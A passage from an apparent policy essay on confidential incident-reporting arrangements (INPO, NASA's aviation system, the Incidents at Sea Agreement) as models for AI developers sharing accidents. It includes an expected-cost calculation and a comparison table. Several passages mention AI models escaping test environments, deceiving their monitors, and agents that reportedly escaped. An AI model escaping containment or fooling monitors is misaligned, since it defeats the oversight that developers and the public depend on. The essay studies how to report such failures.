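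The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In April 2016 a Russian jet flew within an estimated 30 feet of the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and two months later the two governments met in Naples and reaffirmed the rules (Stars and Stripes, 2016). They still held their annual review in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

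The United States and China borrowed much of the text for their own maritime talks, including the private annual consultations. Those talks lapsed for more than two years around the dispute over Taiwan, so copying the rules did not reproduce the Soviet and American habit of meeting regularly. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* gives a possible reason the model fits less well. Both Cold War navies wanted free access to the world's oceans, whereas the United States and China disagree about what the law of the sea permits.

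### Keeping blame and competition out

Someone who has made a dangerous mistake often knows more about it than an investigator could discover. If that person's account can be used to punish them, they have reason to leave out the embarrassing parts, which may be the ones that would help others. INPO's officials made a similar argument about companies, telling GAO that publicity would make managers defensive and encourage them to do only what the rules required.

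Complete immunity would let a careless pilot escape any penalty by filling in a form. The FAA and the aviation community argued about this in the late 1970s, when the agency complained that its original promise of immunity was too broad for it to enforce the rules. The present waiver protects people who make honest mistakes but still lets the FAA act against those who are reckless. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported an unexpected escape, but not one that had ignored repeated warnings about its test environment.

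Competition can discourage reporting in much the same way. If one airline advertised its rival's near misses, the rival would probably stop recording them. INPO uses competition among executives, who dislike hearing a poor grade in front of their peers, but it keeps the grades from customers and investors. An AI exchange could forbid members to mention one another's reports in sales material or lobbying, a rule that would be easier to enforce than a ban on learning from them.

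### What makes a company speak up

A small calculation shows how these bodies can change a company's decision. Suppose a developer has had an accident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it to the forum would cost the company *C* in legal risk and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the accident comes out anyway, and the concealment then costs *H*. The company does better by reporting if

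*C* < *pH*.

Suppose, using invented values, that reporting an accident costs a company *C* = 30, an unreported accident has a *p* = 0.2 chance of being discovered, and discovery costs the company *H* = 100. Silence then has an expected cost of 20, so the company doesn't report. It would report if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to 15, or if a regulator or outside investigator doubled the chance of discovery to 0.4, which would raise the expected cost of silence to 40.

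Warnings from others give a company no reason to report its own accidents if it receives them whether or not it reports. Cybersecurity exchanges have this problem. A forum could withhold warnings worth 15 from members that never contribute, which would raise a member's loss from staying silent from 20 to 35. But withholding an urgent safety warning could hurt the public, so this penalty would suit routine lessons better than emergencies.

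The table compares four of the older arrangements with three for AI.

| Arrangement | Regulator behind it | Legal protection | Host | Threshold for reporting | Shared reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | NRC, which can shut a plant | Evaluations confidential; not a basis for regulatory action | INPO, run by the industry with its own specialist staff | Regular inspections, so little depends on a threshold | Strong |
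| NASA's reporting system | FAA | Names removed; penalties waived for some honest mistakes | NASA | Any safety concern; ten days to qualify for the waiver | Some, though individuals report |
| 1986 convention | None above the states | States may give information in confidence | IAEA | A release that could matter to another country's safety | Strong for civil nuclear power |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | None | Reviews private | The two navies in turn | Listed manoeuvres, but no fixed distance | Weak; both feared an unintended war |
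| Frontier Model Forum | None tied to the exchange | Antitrust safeguards, but no immunity for accidents | The Forum, funded by members | Three categories, none specifically for accidents | Partial |
| SAFE (draft) | None tied to the exchange | Existing legal rights and duties remain | Independent governance planned | Security incidents and near misses, with deadlines | Partial |
| US–China incident channel | None above the states | Unpublished | None announced | Undefined in public | Weak; both fear mistaking an accident for an attack |

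No single condition appears in every successful case. The navies had no regulator and no neutral host, but each could see what the other was doing. INPO could inspect the plants, and the NRC could close them. Rivals seem more willing to discuss a failure when someone else is likely to discover it and the discussion won't be used against them.

AI developers have less of both. The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. The nuclear industry kept reporting duties from discouraging candour by using two channels. Plants had to report the basic facts of serious events to the regulator whatever they told INPO, so discussing an event confidentially neither created that duty nor removed it. An AI law could separate mandatory reporting from confidential discussion in the same way, if it clearly covered accidents like the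 Hugging Face breach.

The choice of host matters too. The oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute was unsuited to overseeing safety because it also lobbied for oil companies. The Frontier Model Forum has engaged in modest advocacy by asking Congress for clearer legal guidance, but its members also fund and oversee it. SAFE's draft would prevent any one company from controlling its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That would help with independence, but a host also needs staff who understand the technology. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's to get such staff, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

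Deadlines are easier to fix. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will file unreliable reports if they must explain an accident's cause too soon. Under the 1986 convention, governments avoid this problem by reporting what they know at the time, and they must send updates later. AI developers could send a rival the time of the accident, the affected systems and a contact name within hours, and leave the cause for a later report.

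### Where AI differs

An AI developer that reports how its model escaped from a test may reveal that the model can find previously unknown software flaws, plan over several days or deceive its monitors. A competitor would learn what is now possible, and perhaps which training methods to try. A rival government might learn that a new hacking tool exists. By comparison, a pilot who reports descending to the wrong altitude reveals almost nothing that a rival airline could use to win passengers.

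This is probably the most serious obstacle to candid reporting about AI, and removing the company's name won't solve it. A developer could describe the failed safeguard without saying how the model got past it, for example by warning others that a commonly used test environment does not isolate models properly. That works when the problem is the environment, but if others need to know about the model's new ability, a report vague enough to protect the developer may be too vague to help them prepare. The two navies left out submarine encounters under a similar pressure, and submarine collisions continued.

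Anonymity also works badly in such a small group. One pilot's mistake is hard to trace among 10,000 reports a month, but in a forum of six frontier developers, the others may recognise a company from the type of model or the date. Reports from individual engineers might help, as they do in aviation, but so few people at a company may know about an escape that even an anonymous account could expose its writer.

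The nuclear companies were also less direct competitors than AI developers are. In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own area, so customers did not move to another company when a plant had trouble. When an AI model has an accident, business users can switch to a competitor within days. Developers do share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster might bring strict rules for all of them. But after a smaller accident, a competitor may gain more customers than it loses through public distrust of AI.

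In this respect, AI looks more like offshore drilling than nuclear power. The oil spill commission noted that oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear operators and had more to lose if inspectors saw their trade secrets. It still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, with protection for proprietary information and assurances about antitrust law. AI changes faster than either industry. A developer may replace its leading model several times between inspections 24 months apart, so a body modelled on INPO would have to inspect much more often or focus on procedures that outlast any one model.

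Finally, an AI developer may not know that it has had an accident. A pilot usually notices a near miss, and a ship's captain certainly notices a collision, but OpenAI reportedly learned from the victim's announcement that its agents had escaped. Better monitoring therefore has to come before better reporting. However, a company that watches its models closely will have more accidents to report than one that doesn't, which gives companies an incentive not to monitor.

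### The data that would settle the question

The number of reports made to an AI exchange would be hard to interpret on its own. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a foundation for charter airlines, shows monthly safety reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that operations may have become safer, the season may have made a difference, or people may have reported less.

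A better test would compare the exchange's records with accidents that outsiders discovered independently. Suppose members report 30 accidents in a year, while victims, journalists and government testers find 20, and 6 appear on both lists. Members then reported 6 of the outsiders' 20, or 30%. If those 20 are typical, members reported about 30% of all accidents, so the total would be about 100. The estimate of 100 is likely to be too low if large accidents are more likely to appear on both lists, because many small ones would then be on neither.

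The dates of the reports matter as much as their number. Reporting an accident the day after a newspaper exposes it should not count as candour, so each record would need to show when the company found out, when it told the exchange and when the accident became public. If most reports came before anyone outside knew, members would be volunteering information rather than mainly explaining accidents that competitors had already heard about.

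An exchange could publish a few more figures without naming anyone:

- how many members contributed at least one report about their own systems, and how many only received reports
- how many reports concerned near misses
- how many members changed a safeguard or a test because of another member's report
- how often the same kind of failure happened again at a company that had received a warning

With only six members, even these totals could expose someone, so an outside auditor might have to check the records and publish ranges once a year. For the US–China channel, the two governments could publish how many alerts each sent and how long each took to answer, without saying what the alerts were about. A year with no alerts would be hard to interpret at first, but much easier if outsiders had found several accidents that year in one country that affected the other.
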